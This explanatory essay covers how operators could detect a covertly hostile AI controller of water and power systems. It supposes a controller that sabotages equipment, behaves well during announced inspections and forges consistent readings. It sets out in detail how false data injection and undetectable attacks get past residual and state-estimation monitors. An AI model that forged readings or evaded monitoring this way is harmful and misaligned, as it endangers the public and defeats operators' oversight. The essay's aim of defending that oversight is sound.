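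On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said with "98% certainty" that the country was not under cyberattack. According to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), his reasons were that nobody had claimed responsibility and that officials saw no suspicious traffic or footprints going in or out. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also denied an attack. Mullin said a technology expert had told him AI was probably responsible, but he meant that AI was changing code faster than older systems could handle.

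Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, said in WGCU's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) that ransomware would have caused a day-long outage and displayed a demand for payment. He said a state trying to destroy systems would have caused longer outages, and spies would probably have caused no noticeable outages.

If a fault is brief and recoverable, no one claims responsibility, and the logs show no suspicious outside connection, there are good reasons to doubt an ordinary attack from outside. The same facts would be much weaker evidence against a hostile controller, which already has access, needs no such connection, and gains nothing by claiming responsibility. Sabotage disguised as ordinary degradation would also look like brief, recoverable faults. An operator who finds no intruder in the network logs has therefore ruled out only some of the ways an AI controller could be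 hostile.

Several experts wanted more investigation. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked how companies that did not know the cause could know it was not an attack. His question is a fair challenge to a hasty denial, although investigators can sometimes rule out one cause before they find the right one. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures but said that nobody could exclude it. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, thought pure coincidence was unlikely and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency.

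Marlin's argument does not require an attacker. Suppose failures this large normally happen independently, about once a week across the country. Six or more would occur in the same week about once in 1,700 weeks. If a rush of software changes raises the average to four a week, six or more will occur in about one week in five. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports such a rush, with Microsoft fixing about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier, because AI tools were finding flaws faster. The weekly averages are made up, but they show how a shared innocent cause can make an alarming cluster unremarkable.

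### Worse service with no saboteur

AI can also degrade a system when no one is hostile and no part has failed. In RAND's grid simulations, the grid performed well until a critical mass of operators had AI, which let them choose from a much wider range of actions.

This trouble would come from how the operators' decisions interacted, and examining any one controller might show nothing wrong. A grid operator might well suspect the AI controller anyway, because the trouble would start after AI was introduced, get worse as its use spread, and leave no broken equipment to find.

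Timing could help separate the two explanations. If service worsens when neighbouring operators adopt AI, and the operator's own controller hasn't changed, interaction is the better explanation. Switching one's own region back to conventional software is a less reliable test. In the simulations, the operators without AI were the ones that struggled, so removing a harmless controller could make service worse, and an operator might misread the decline as evidence that the controller had been doing a good job. The simulations show only that such a decline is possible, and real grids may behave differently.

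### Why strong evidence can still leave sabotage unlikely

Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted in Entrepreneur, advises people to assume by default that they are seeing an outage, not an attack. This makes sense because ordinary faults are much more common than sabotage.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 anomalies at a water company is sabotage. Suppose also that every act of sabotage leaves a certain odd log entry, but only 1 in 100 innocent faults does. The entry is then 100 times as likely to appear after sabotage as after an innocent fault. Among 10,000 anomalies, the one act of sabotage and about 100 innocent faults leave the entry, so an anomaly with the entry has only about a 1 percent chance of being sabotage.

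The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' rule, is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the chance of sabotage divided by the chance of an innocent cause. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is under sabotage than under an innocent cause. Here it is 100. Multiplying the odds before the evidence, 1 to 9,999, by 100 gives odds of 100 to 9,999, or about a 1 percent chance of sabotage.

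The starting rate matters as much as the evidence, and nobody has measured it for AI controllers. The table gives the probability of sabotage under different assumptions:

| Share of anomalies that are sabotage | Likelihood ratio of 100 | Likelihood ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |

Two people who agree on everything in the log can therefore still disagree about whether the controller is sabotaging the system. It helps if they write down their starting rates before an incident, because otherwise each can later pick a rate that supports what they already believed.

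A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 100 would raise the combined ratio to 10,000, but only if the two are independent. A power surge can corrupt a log and damage a pump on the same night. Once an engineer has considered the surge, the damaged pump may be only twice as likely under sabotage as under an ordinary fault, which makes the combined ratio 200. The probability of sabotage is then about 2 percent instead of 50.

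The example also treats each anomaly separately, but a hostile controller would probably cause many. Operators should therefore keep the 1 percent cases on file and consider them together to judge whether the controller is hostile. The probability that justifies a switchover depends on how much harm would come from switching needlessly and how much from leaving a hostile controller in charge. Even a small probability can matter when the possible harm is large.

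### Patterns that raise the odds

Ordinary faults have many unrelated causes, while a saboteur usually has an aim and wants to avoid being caught. That aim and caution can produce four patterns across many faults, but each pattern also has innocent explanations that an operator needs to test.

One possible sign of sabotage is that faults keep favouring one outcome. Suppose the controller misjudges demand badly on 12 mornings, and on 11 of them the tank is too low. If errors were equally likely in either direction, 11 or more on the low side would happen only about 3 times in 1,000. But wear often pushes errors in one direction too. A worn pump delivers less water than expected, never more, and a controller that is supposed to save electricity may run the tank low for that reason. An engineer can measure the pump's output on site and work out how much of the shortfall wear explains. Investigators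 also need to name the suspected outcome before they go through the records, because anyone who searches long enough will find something that the faults have in common.

Faults that cluster when oversight is weak can also point to sabotage. Suppose a pump has stopped 20 times without explanation in a year, and 12 of the stops came at weekends, when fewer people are in the control room. If stops were spread evenly over the week, about 6 would fall at weekends. If a saboteur would place 60 percent of its stops at weekends, a count of 12 is about 71 times more likely under sabotage than under evenly spread faults.

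That figure depends heavily on which innocent explanation sabotage is compared with. Small problems may wait until Monday for repair and turn into bigger ones, so ordinary stops might be twice as common on a weekend day as on a weekday. The same 12 stops are then less than 3 times as likely under sabotage as under ordinary faults. The company can check which comparison is fair by looking at similar pumps controlled by conventional software at sites with the same weekend staffing.

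A fault that disappears during an inspection could be sabotage, because a hostile controller that expects a visit has a reason to behave well until the technician leaves. It could also be a loose wire that moved back into place when the technician opened the cabinet. Technicians also tend to visit when trouble is at its worst, and it often eases by itself afterward. The company could compare announced visits with unannounced ones, arranged by telephone so that the controller cannot see them in the work schedule. A loose wire should recover equally often on both kinds of visit. If the fault disappears before announced visits but technicians still find it on unannounced ones, an innocent explanation is much harder to believe. The comparison would be unreliable if the controller could detect the technician through a camera or a door sensor.

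The remaining pattern is damage to the fallback, where backup batteries fail and manual switches stick while the equipment the controller uses stays in good order. This damage leaves people more dependent on the controller. But neglect produces the same pattern, since staff soon notice a fault in equipment they use every day and may not notice a dead battery for a year. Accidents can also hit a main system and its backup together. In September 2026, a telecommunications failure and an accidentally cut backup fibre line delayed more than 1,000 flights on the US East Coast, according to CNA's *Thousands of US flights snarled before FAA resolves telecom problem* (2026). A company can compare its backup equipment with equipment of the same age and maintenance history at sites the AI does not control. If batteries fail equally often at both, neglect is the more likely cause.

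An operator who finds two of these patterns can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios, because one innocent cause can produce both. A staff shortage, for example, would let weekend faults grow and leave backup batteries untested. The operator should check for shared causes before treating the patterns as separate evidence.

All of these comparisons also need an accurate record of what failed and when. A controller that writes the fault log could record a Saturday stop as happening on Tuesday, or omit faults that clear before a technician visits. It would have more trouble changing technicians' handwritten notes and invoices for new parts. At Natanz, the screens showed normal operation, but the inspectors' cameras still recorded workers taking broken centrifuges out of the building.

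## Working out which readings the controller could falsify

Most measurements in a modern plant pass through several computers before anyone sees them, and an AI controller may be able to write to some of those computers. Before operators use a reading to judge the controller, they need to know whether the controller could have falsified it.

### Following a reading from the gauge to the screen

An engineer can pick one reading, follow it from the equipment to the screen, and check at each point what the controller has permission to change. For the level in the town's water tank, the result might look like this:

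| Point on the path | What happens there | Can the controller write there? | Effect of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Turns water pressure into an electrical signal | No | None |
| Pump-station computer | Converts the signal to metres with a stored scale | Yes, it can update settings remotely | Local control and the screen both use a false level |
| Radio link | Carries the value to the control room | No | None |
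| Telemetry server | Stores current and past values | Yes | Every screen and report shows a false level |
| Alarm software | Compares the level with its limits | Yes, it can adjust the limits | The level on the screen is right but no alarm sounds |

The engineer should read the permissions from the running system, because a drawing made at installation may leave out an account the vendor added later for maintenance.

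A "no" in the table doesn't always make a reading safe. If the gauge measures pressure in a pipe below the tank, a pump on the same pipe can change that pressure. The gauge would still work correctly, but its reading would no longer reflect the tank's level. The engineer also has to check what the controller can do to the equipment around each sensor.

Equipment states, such as whether a pump is on, need the same treatment. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues tried this on a room-sized water treatment plant. They made an acid pump ignore a stop command while reporting that it had stopped. An operator would have seen a pump marked "off" and water that kept getting more acidic. A test that added up small deviations over time caught the mismatch, but one that judged each moment separately missed it.

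Once the engineer has traced every reading, it helps to group the readings by the points they pass through. If the tank's level gauge, inflow meter and outflow meter all report through a telemetry server that the controller can write to, the controller can falsify all three readings together, so they are not independent checks on one another.

### Finding the readings that are missing

Tracing a site's existing readings will not reveal a measurement that nobody takes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method safety engineers use to find hazards, starts instead from the decisions that people or machines have to make. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, draws the control loops, lists the commands that would be unsafe, and works out what could cause each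 one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI and describes four ways a command can be unsafe: it can be missing when needed, present when not needed, badly timed, or too long or short.

A site with an AI controller has two control loops: the controller regulates the tank, and the operators supervise the controller. The operators' strongest command is to switch to the fallback, and the most dangerous failure in their loop is not giving that command when it is needed.

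To find the causes, Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives analysts unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because …". The operators are the ones who decide on a switchover, so here the sentence becomes "the operators wrongly believe the tank is at 4 metres because …". A diagram in Thomas (2017), *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, lists the kinds of flaw to look for, including missing, delayed, inaccurate and incorrect feedback. At the tank, the answers might be:

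- Nobody measures the pressure at the far end of town, where a shortage would show first.
- The screen shows a level that is 20 minutes old with a current time beside it.
- The gauge has drifted since its last calibration.
- The telemetry server holds a value that the gauge never sent.

Ordinary faults could cause all four, and STPA is most often used to prevent accidents. To detect a hostile controller, the analyst should also ask, for each answer, whether the controller could cause this deliberately and which other readings it would have to change to match.

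That question matters because older methods can badly underestimate the danger. If each of three gauges gives a false reading one day in 1,000, and the faults are independent, all three will be false on the same day only once in a billion days. A controller that can write to the server they share can falsify all three at any time. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more generally that tools such as fault trees rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete.

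STPA also has limits here. Barrett and colleagues treat people as the controller and put the AI inside the process they control, which fits the operators' loop. They leave automated AI controllers out of scope, so the analyst has to work through the tank's own loop without their list of AI-related causes. They also warn that no method of this kind is guaranteed to find every hazard.

### False readings that still add up

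Operators can check some readings against each other because the process obeys physical laws. Before it reaches the town's tank, the water might pass through a small treatment tank with a base area of 2 square metres. If 0.10 cubic metres flow in each minute and 0.06 flow out, the level rises by

(0.10 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.02 metres a minute.

By mass balance, the water that enters the tank and does not leave must still be in it. If the water is 1 metre deep and the walls are 2.5 metres high, the tank will overflow after 75 minutes.

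A residual is the difference between what a model predicts and what the sensors report. Here it is the reported rise minus the rise that the reported flows imply. The table shows it for true readings and for two attempts to hide the rising water:

| | Inflow (m³/min) | Outflow (m³/min) | Rise (m/min) | Residual (m/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| False level only | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.02 |
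| False level and outflow | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

If the controller falsifies only the level, reporting it as flat, the falsification can be detected because within ten minutes the reported level is 20 centimetres below the one the flows predict. If the controller also raises the reported outflow to 0.10, all three readings are consistent while the tank fills, so a more sensitive alarm on them would not help.

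The false outflow reading implies that 2.4 cubic metres more water left the tank each hour than really did, so a meter further down the pipe will show a shortfall. To hide this, the controller would have to falsify that meter as well, then the next one, until it reached a reading it could not change.

Mass balance can also miss a false level reading, because it checks only changes in the level. If the gauge always reads 50 centimetres too low, the reported level still rises and falls exactly as the flows predict. An error that appeared suddenly would cause a jump in the reported level, but one that grew by a millimetre a minute would look like a 2 percent error in the inflow meter and would reach 60 centimetres after ten hours.

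Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, simulated this kind of slow error in a chemical reactor. An attacker made the reported liquid level fall gradually further below the true level, so the reactor's ordinary controller kept adding liquid. The reactor overflowed about 34 hours after the attack began. A standard detector that compared predicted and received readings gave no alarm before the level became unsafe.

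### The same weakness in power grids

Grid operators check thousands of meter readings against each other using state estimation, which calculates the most likely condition of the grid from those readings. There are usually more meters than unknown quantities, so a faulty meter's readings tend to be inconsistent with the others.

In a simplified case, two lines carry 100 and 50 megawatts into a substation, and a third meter measures the total of 150. If someone changes only the first reading to 120, the readings no longer add up. If they also change the total to 170, the readings add up again, even though two of them are false.

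Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for any grid whose readings follow a linear model,

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown condition of the grid, and e is the meters' ordinary error. The matrix H gives the expected readings for any condition. The software calculates the best estimate of x, written x̂, and raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large.

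Now let c be any false change in the grid's condition. If that change were real, the readings would change by Hc. An attacker who adds exactly Hc to the readings shifts the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual stays the same. Readings that passed the check will still pass, however large the false change is. In the substation example, c is 20 extra megawatts on the first line, and Hc adds 20 to the first reading and 20 to the total.

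In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could in most cases put a chosen error into one estimated quantity by changing the readings of only 10 meters.

### What operators would see

A replay shows operators genuine readings from an earlier time, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. The old readings obey the mass balance because they came from the real plant, but they don't respond to anything happening now. An operator might open an outlet valve and see no change in the level, or notice that the inflow reading didn't rise after a heavy storm. Real gauge readings also vary slightly, so two days of readings that match to the last digit are suspicious.

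Covert manipulation is much harder to spot because the false readings still respond to the operator's actions. The attacker calculates how the sabotage changes each reading and subtracts that effect. If an operator opens the outlet wider, the level on the screen falls by the expected amount while the real level stays dangerously high, so the operator may not learn of the problem until water spills onto the floor.

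*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives an example using a model of a town's water network with seven pressure sensors. Water drained from a reservoir while all seven sensors showed normal pressure. Only one reading was false, because a pump kept the pressure normal at the other six sensors. A flow meter between the reservoir and the pump would have exposed the loss unless the attacker had falsified its reading too.

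### When an attack leaves no trace

Pasqualetti and colleagues also worked out when such attacks are possible. An attack is undetectable if some normal run of the plant, perhaps from a different starting condition, would have produced the same readings. Their model is

E dx/dt = Ax + Bu and y = Cx + Du,

where x is the condition of the plant, y is the readings, and u is whatever the attacker adds. E and A describe how the plant behaves, and C describes what the sensors measure. B and D describe which parts of the equipment and which readings the attacker can affect.

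What counts as undetectable depends on the monitor. A static monitor checks only whether the readings at one moment fit together. It misses an attack if, at every moment, some condition x satisfies

Cx + Du = 0.

A static monitor therefore can't detect any attack that changes the equipment and leaves the readings true, since true readings always fit together.

A dynamic monitor also knows how the plant should change over time, so it is harder to fool. An undetectable attack exists only if there is a number s, a nonzero change x and an attack g such that

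(sE − A)x = Bg and Cx + Dg = 0.

The first equation requires the hidden change to follow the physics of the system, where s determines how the change grows or fades. The second requires the change to have no effect on the readings.

Suppose the controller can falsify the small treatment tank's level reading, but both flow meters are accurate. The equations then have a solution only when s is zero, which corresponds to a constant error in the level reading that a mass balance cannot detect. If the controller can also change a flow and falsify its meter, the equations have a solution for every s, and the real level can rise or fall without the change showing in the readings.

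On a standard test grid with 14 nodes, false data in as few as four meters can fool a static monitor. But if one measurement of a generator's rotor angle is certain to be correct, a dynamic monitor can detect any falsification of the other readings. Adding a secret test signal can expose replayed readings, but an attacker can still design an undetectable attack without knowing the signal.

### What the controller has that an intruder lacks

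These results assume an attacker who knows the exact model of the plant, sees its full condition at all times and has unlimited computing power. Human intruders rarely have anything close to that knowledge, access or computing power. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that a grid's layout changes often, through daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and that many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators may also notice that something is wrong. The linear model becomes less accurate on large grids, so data designed to fit the model may not fit the real grid.

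Other assumptions help the defender. The conditions for undetectable attacks leave out measurement noise, but real meters are noisy and real models are approximate. A monitor has to tolerate some mismatch between readings and model to avoid constant false alarms, and an attacker can keep the mismatch within that tolerance. An attack that is detectable in theory may therefore go unnoticed.

An AI controller comes much closer than an intruder to the attacker in the theory:

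| What consistent false readings require | Human intruder | AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| The current layout of the system | Has to discover it and keep up with changes | Receives updates because it needs them to work |
| A model of the process | Has to steal or build one | May have learned one from years of data |
| The true readings | Needs continued access to the network | Receives them all day |
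| The ability to change readings | Has to break into meters or servers | May process the telemetry as part of its job |
| Matching records | Has to alter or erase logs | May write the logs itself |

Some controllers, such as Google's cooling system, already predict the effects of their actions. Such predictions would give a more general controller a good starting point for forging readings, though they don't show that current controllers could forge a whole plant's readings.

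Ordinary computer security offers limited protection against a controller that falsifies readings. Encryption and digital signatures can stop an outsider from inserting messages, but the controller is an authorised sender. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that such methods are ineffective against authorised insiders, and cite the Maroochy water breach in Australia as an example.

The controller itself needs true readings to keep the process from visibly failing, so if it falsifies the level at the telemetry server, the true level is still available at the pump station. A technician can compare the station's own display with the server's reading. If the controller instead changes the stored scale at the pump station, that display will also be wrong, and the technician has to measure the water directly.

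The controller's model of the system may also be least accurate in conditions it has rarely seen. A controller that has learned from three quiet years might forge convincing readings for an ordinary day but get the pressures wrong after a water main bursts. Readings from unusual days are therefore especially worth checking by hand.

### Asking the AI what it knows

AI researchers have studied a similar problem, in which people judge an AI system by sensors that it can affect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Planning software uses the predictions to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, which could then show happy people regardless of what was really happening.

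To predict what the tampered cameras will show, the model may need information about the tampering. It could therefore contain evidence that the cameras are wrong, and the problem is how to extract it. If a tank's controller had to work out the real level before it could forge the reported one, the real level might be recoverable from its internal calculations.

Training the controller to answer questions truthfully by rewarding correct answers is hard, because people can only mark the answers they can check. If a false gauge convinces them that the tank is at 4 metres, they will mark "4 metres" as correct. The training could then produce a controller that reports what people would believe from the gauge. Whenever the gauge is accurate, the controller's answers would look the same as honest ones. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between the AI's model of the world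 and a human's.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests part of this problem experimentally, using four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success when the real outcome was failure. In the simplest, a short computer program describes a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description includes a diamond. In one tampered example, a robber takes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness remains, and altered code makes the shine and description checks pass.

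The other collections contain stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor about its profits, passages of text with misleading edits, and computer programs that pass their tests but are wrong.

The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to build tampering detectors from the models' internal activity without using the true outcomes. For training, they had some simple examples in which tampering was impossible and many others in which it might have occurred. One method used cases where the measurements disagreed, in the hope that signs of partial tampering would also appear when every measurement had been tampered with.

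Four methods beat the simple alternatives on the diamond examples, and the method based on disagreement did best on the stories. On the computer programs, the simple alternatives did better than the new methods. No method matched a detector trained on the true outcomes, which an operator would not have.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small by 2026 standards, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Roger and colleagues called several of their examples artificial, and none of the examples involved a physical plant.

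By 2026, developers such as OpenAI were also monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, but a controller that only outputs valve settings may not write any.

An operator who wants to try such detectors later can start collecting the data now. While commissioning a plant, technicians can read the gauges by hand to confirm which telemetry is true. Those records would serve as the trusted examples, and records of later disagreements between readings would also be useful, as long as the operator stores both where the controller cannot change them. The detectors also need access to the model's internal activity, so the operator should secure that access in the vendor contract.

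## Placing sensors the controller cannot reach

Hand readings taken during commissioning give an operator a trusted historical record. To judge the controller while it runs, the operator also needs trusted current readings from sensors whose output the controller can neither alter nor predict in detail. These sensors cost money at every site, so operators need to know what counts as independent and how few sensors are enough.

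### What independence requires

A second sensor can reveal a fault in the first, but it doesn't protect against a hostile controller that can alter both readings. A town might add a second level gauge to its water tank, from another maker and using sound waves instead of water pressure, to detect drift in the first. But if both gauges report to the same telemetry server and the controller can write to that server, it can set both readings to 4 metres while the tank drains.

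To be independent, a reading needs its own path all the way from the water to the person who looks at it:

| Part of the path | What the controller could do if it shares this part | Separate version at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Run a pump that changes the pressure at the gauge | A float in the tank itself |
| Power supply | Cut the gauge's power before draining the tank | A battery that only the float uses |
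| Clock | Make old readings look current | A clock that staff set by hand |
| Communication path | Replace the reading on its way | A mobile-phone link from the float |
| Display | Show a different value from the one that arrived | A small screen on the duty engineer's desk |
| Maintainer | Order a recalibration that introduces an error | A technician who takes orders only from a person |

It is easy to overlook that the clock used to timestamp readings must also be out of the controller's reach. With the pump off, average demand lowers the water by 60 centimetres an hour, so a 20-minute-old reading that looks current hides a drop of 20 centimetres. A controller may also find it easier to cut off a gauge than to forge its readings, so the screen should raise an alarm whenever the float stops sending readings.

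The controller should not be able to read the float either. If it can, it may notice that the float has stuck and act then. The drawback is that a harmless controller could have used the reading to run the tank better.

Technicians should do hand checks at random times. If they always come on Tuesday at nine, a hostile controller needs to keep the level correct only at that time.

### How many readings to protect

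An operator with thousands of meters cannot build a separate path for each one. For power grids, the number needed can be calculated. False meter readings can pass the grid's usual check if they are consistent with one another. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010), Bobba and colleagues showed that protecting a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect this attack. A basic set has one measurement for each unknown quantity, chosen so that together they determine all the unknowns.

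The substation from the previous section shows why. It has two unknowns, the flows on its two lines, which are actually 100 and 50 megawatts, and a third meter measures their total. If the operator protects only the total meter, the controller can report 120 and 30, which still add up to 150. If the operator protects the total meter and the first line's meter, the second line's flow has to be 50, so the operator can tell that any other reading is false.

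Two protected meters are not enough, though, if they provide the same information. If the operator protects a meter at each end of the first line, both measure the same 100 megawatts, and the controller can still report 80 on the second line and a total of 180.

More generally, false readings stay consistent in the linear model if the controller adds Hc to the true ones, where c is a false change in the grid's condition. Let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. Since the controller cannot change those readings, it can use only a change c for which

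H_P c = 0.

If H_P has as many independent rows as there are unknowns, the only solution is c = 0, so the controller cannot falsify readings and keep them consistent. With fewer independent rows, some nonzero c solves the equation, and a controller that can write to all the other meters can use it to falsify their readings without detection.

One limit of the result is that the linear model, which engineers call the DC model, is an approximation. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) points out that several proposed defences cover only this model, not the more accurate nonlinear one, even though researchers have extended the hidden attack to the nonlinear model.

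A grid can also need many protected meters. One with 500 unknowns needs at least 500, plus spares. When a line goes out of service for maintenance, its meter reads zero and no longer helps determine anything else, which may leave the set one meter short. If a protected meter breaks, its reading will conflict with the others, and without a spare the operator may not be able to tell which one is wrong.

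Encryption alone does not give a meter the protection the proof requires, because a controller that processes the telemetry can change the reading after it arrives. The comparison has to run on a computer that the controller cannot write to. Even then, it detects only false data, not damage that the controller reports truthfully.

### Comparing the sources of evidence

Operators can get independent evidence from equipment, laboratories and people. The delays in the table are rough:

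| Source | What it reveals | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical tap on a gauge's wire | The signal before any computer converts it | Seconds | A faulty gauge misleads the tap too |
| One-way data link | Whatever enters it, safe from changes on the way | Seconds | It also carries values that were false when they entered |
| Phasor measurement on a grid | The voltage at one point and the timing of its cycle | Under a second | It needs a very accurate clock, usually set by satellite |
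| Vibration or power-draw sensor | Whether a machine is running, and how hard | Seconds to minutes | Staff need a record of normal behaviour to compare it with |
| Laboratory sample | What is in the water or the product | Hours to days | It covers one place at one moment |
| Inspection | Conditions that no sensor measures | Hours to months | People miss things |
| Customers | Whether the service reaches them | Until the service suffers | Reports come late and are often vague |
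| Neighbouring operators | Conditions on shared lines or pipes | Minutes | They see only the boundary |

Many gauges send their reading as a small current in a wire, which an electrical tap can measure. A second meter on that wire shows the value before the pump-station computer applies its stored scale, so changing the scale no longer hides the gauge's reading. Power-draw sensors are just as simple. In the water-treatment experiment where an acid pump kept running while it reported that it had stopped, one around the pump's power cable would have shown the current still flowing.

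A one-way link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. CISA and its partner agencies recommend a related arrangement, in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system that has no lasting access to the plant's network. This works for an AI that only gives advice, but a controller has to send commands into the network. The one-way link therefore has to protect the independent display instead, and should take its signal from as close to the gauge as possible.

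Phasor measurements fit the mathematical result well because they directly measure the linear model's unknowns, the voltage phase angles. A phase angle describes how far the voltage's cycle at one place runs ahead of or behind its cycle at another. Bobba and colleagues included independent checks on selected unknowns, alongside protected meters, as a way to detect false data. But phasor data no longer provides an independent check if the grid company sends it through the controller's server, where the controller could alter it.

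Some of these checks need no new equipment. CISA and its partners advise training plant staff to check AI output against their own senses and other sensor readings, including vibration, temperature and voltage. A worker who hears a pump running while the screen shows it stopped has made an independent measurement, but it helps only if someone takes the report seriously.

A source is useful only if it reports within the time available. The float and a power-draw sensor would reveal a draining tank within minutes. Customers might not notice until the pressure fell, when most of the tank's 6 hours and 40 minutes of water had gone. A laboratory result that takes two days would come too late for a draining tank, but it might be the best check on a controller that also doses the chlorine.

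A company with 400 tanks may not be able to afford a separate float for each one. It could instead buy 20 portable floats and move them to randomly chosen tanks every week. If the controller falsifies the level at one tank, there is a 5 percent chance that a float is there in any given week and about a 93 percent chance that one is there at least once in a year. This can catch slow sabotage but would usually miss a tank that empties in an afternoon, so the most important tanks need permanent floats.

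### Restoring a grid that reported false data

In 2016, the US military's research agency, DARPA, began funding tools for restoring a power grid during a cyberattack, when the grid's own data might be false. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the programme, called RADICS. Its manager, Walter Weiss, gave the example of a substation that has no power but appears on operators' screens to have it, so they might never restore power to the area.

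The programme tested its tools on Plum Island, off the tip of Long Island, where researchers had built small working substations. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* describes exercises there on live 13.2-kilovolt equipment cut off from the wider grid. Participants had to perform a black start, which means restarting a dead grid without outside power. In seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020, volunteers from utilities worked with the researchers while a hostile team attacked them.

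In the exercise of 1 to 7 November 2018, the operators had to bring power to one critical site, substation by substation, from a utility that was still running, while keeping that utility free of malware (Defense One, 2018). According to CyberScoop, the scenario assumed that the power had already been out for weeks.

Some of the tools gave operators independent readings of the grid's true condition, and others set up isolated emergency networks so that responders could coordinate without the compromised one. The association of rural electric cooperatives tested a system that combined sensors with network monitoring. T&D World describes it as a way to see what is happening when the grid and its communications are down.

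A related DARPA programme tried to check the grid's control devices from a distance. Every computer gives off faint radio signals as it works. A sensor from Perspecta Labs learned the signals a device gave off while running its normal software, then raised an alert when they changed. At its first exercise, the sensor was not tough enough for the weather or reliable enough for live use. By the last exercise, it was warning the other teams of possible malicious activity. The method would probably suit simple devices in substations better than the AI controller itself, whose normal activity may vary too much to produce a clear pattern.

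In the final exercise, utility staff and members of the National Guard ran the tools instead of the researchers. DARPA calls the result proof that the tools can catch threats on the grid, but it was judging its own programme, and its account gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The volunteers also knew that an attack was under way. Operators with a covertly hostile controller would have to decide to look for an attack while the lights were working and their screens looked normal.

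DARPA also listed problems that remained in 2021. Responders had no good way to examine an infected grid device on site, so a team led by the research institute SRI was designing a port that would let them. Utilities that lost their main control software could spend weeks building a model of the grid by hand, and Carnegie Mellon University had written prototype software to do it in minutes on a laptop. An operator with an AI controller could also lack a grid model to compare independent readings with. If the only current model is inside the controller, the operator should keep another.

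According to Idaho National Laboratory, the US Energy Department's Liberty Eclipse training grew out of the 2018 black-start exercise. In the training, utility teams practise on systems much like their own.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from northern Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. It was an accident, but the operators at its centre had the kind of outside evidence that could expose a hostile controller, and they did not use it in time. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

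The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m., and the operators got no warning that it had stopped. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements, but the operators would have had to search many screens to find the ones they needed. They took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

When the main server failed at 2:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a standby machine, which failed 13 minutes later. Control-room wall charts fed by the same computers began to draw flat lines, and there is no sign that any operator noticed. A few charts had their own direct connection and worked all afternoon. But even a fully independent sensor can measure the wrong thing, and these charts mostly showed the grid's frequency, which was a poor guide to the condition of FirstEnergy's lines.

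The operators got better information by telephone. At 2:32, the neighbouring utility AEP called about a line the two companies shared, which had switched off five minutes earlier and come back by itself. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of this, and they let the matter drop. Although AEP wasn't reporting an emergency, its call was good evidence that the alarms had failed, because a working alarm system would have recorded the event.

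Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's major lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. AEP called again at 3:19 to say equipment on site confirmed the earlier event, and FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. From 3:35 the calls came quickly. Power plants reported voltage spikes, and the regional coordinator, MISO, called about a possible overload. The Perry nuclear plant called three times in about ten minutes, and by the last call its operator expected the plant to shut down. FirstEnergy's staff began to believe something was wrong but thought it was on someone else's system.

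At 3:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the company's computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. The staff had known about the failed servers since the first automatic page at 2:41 and had restarted the main one at 3:08, but they had not told the control room or checked with it that the alarms worked.

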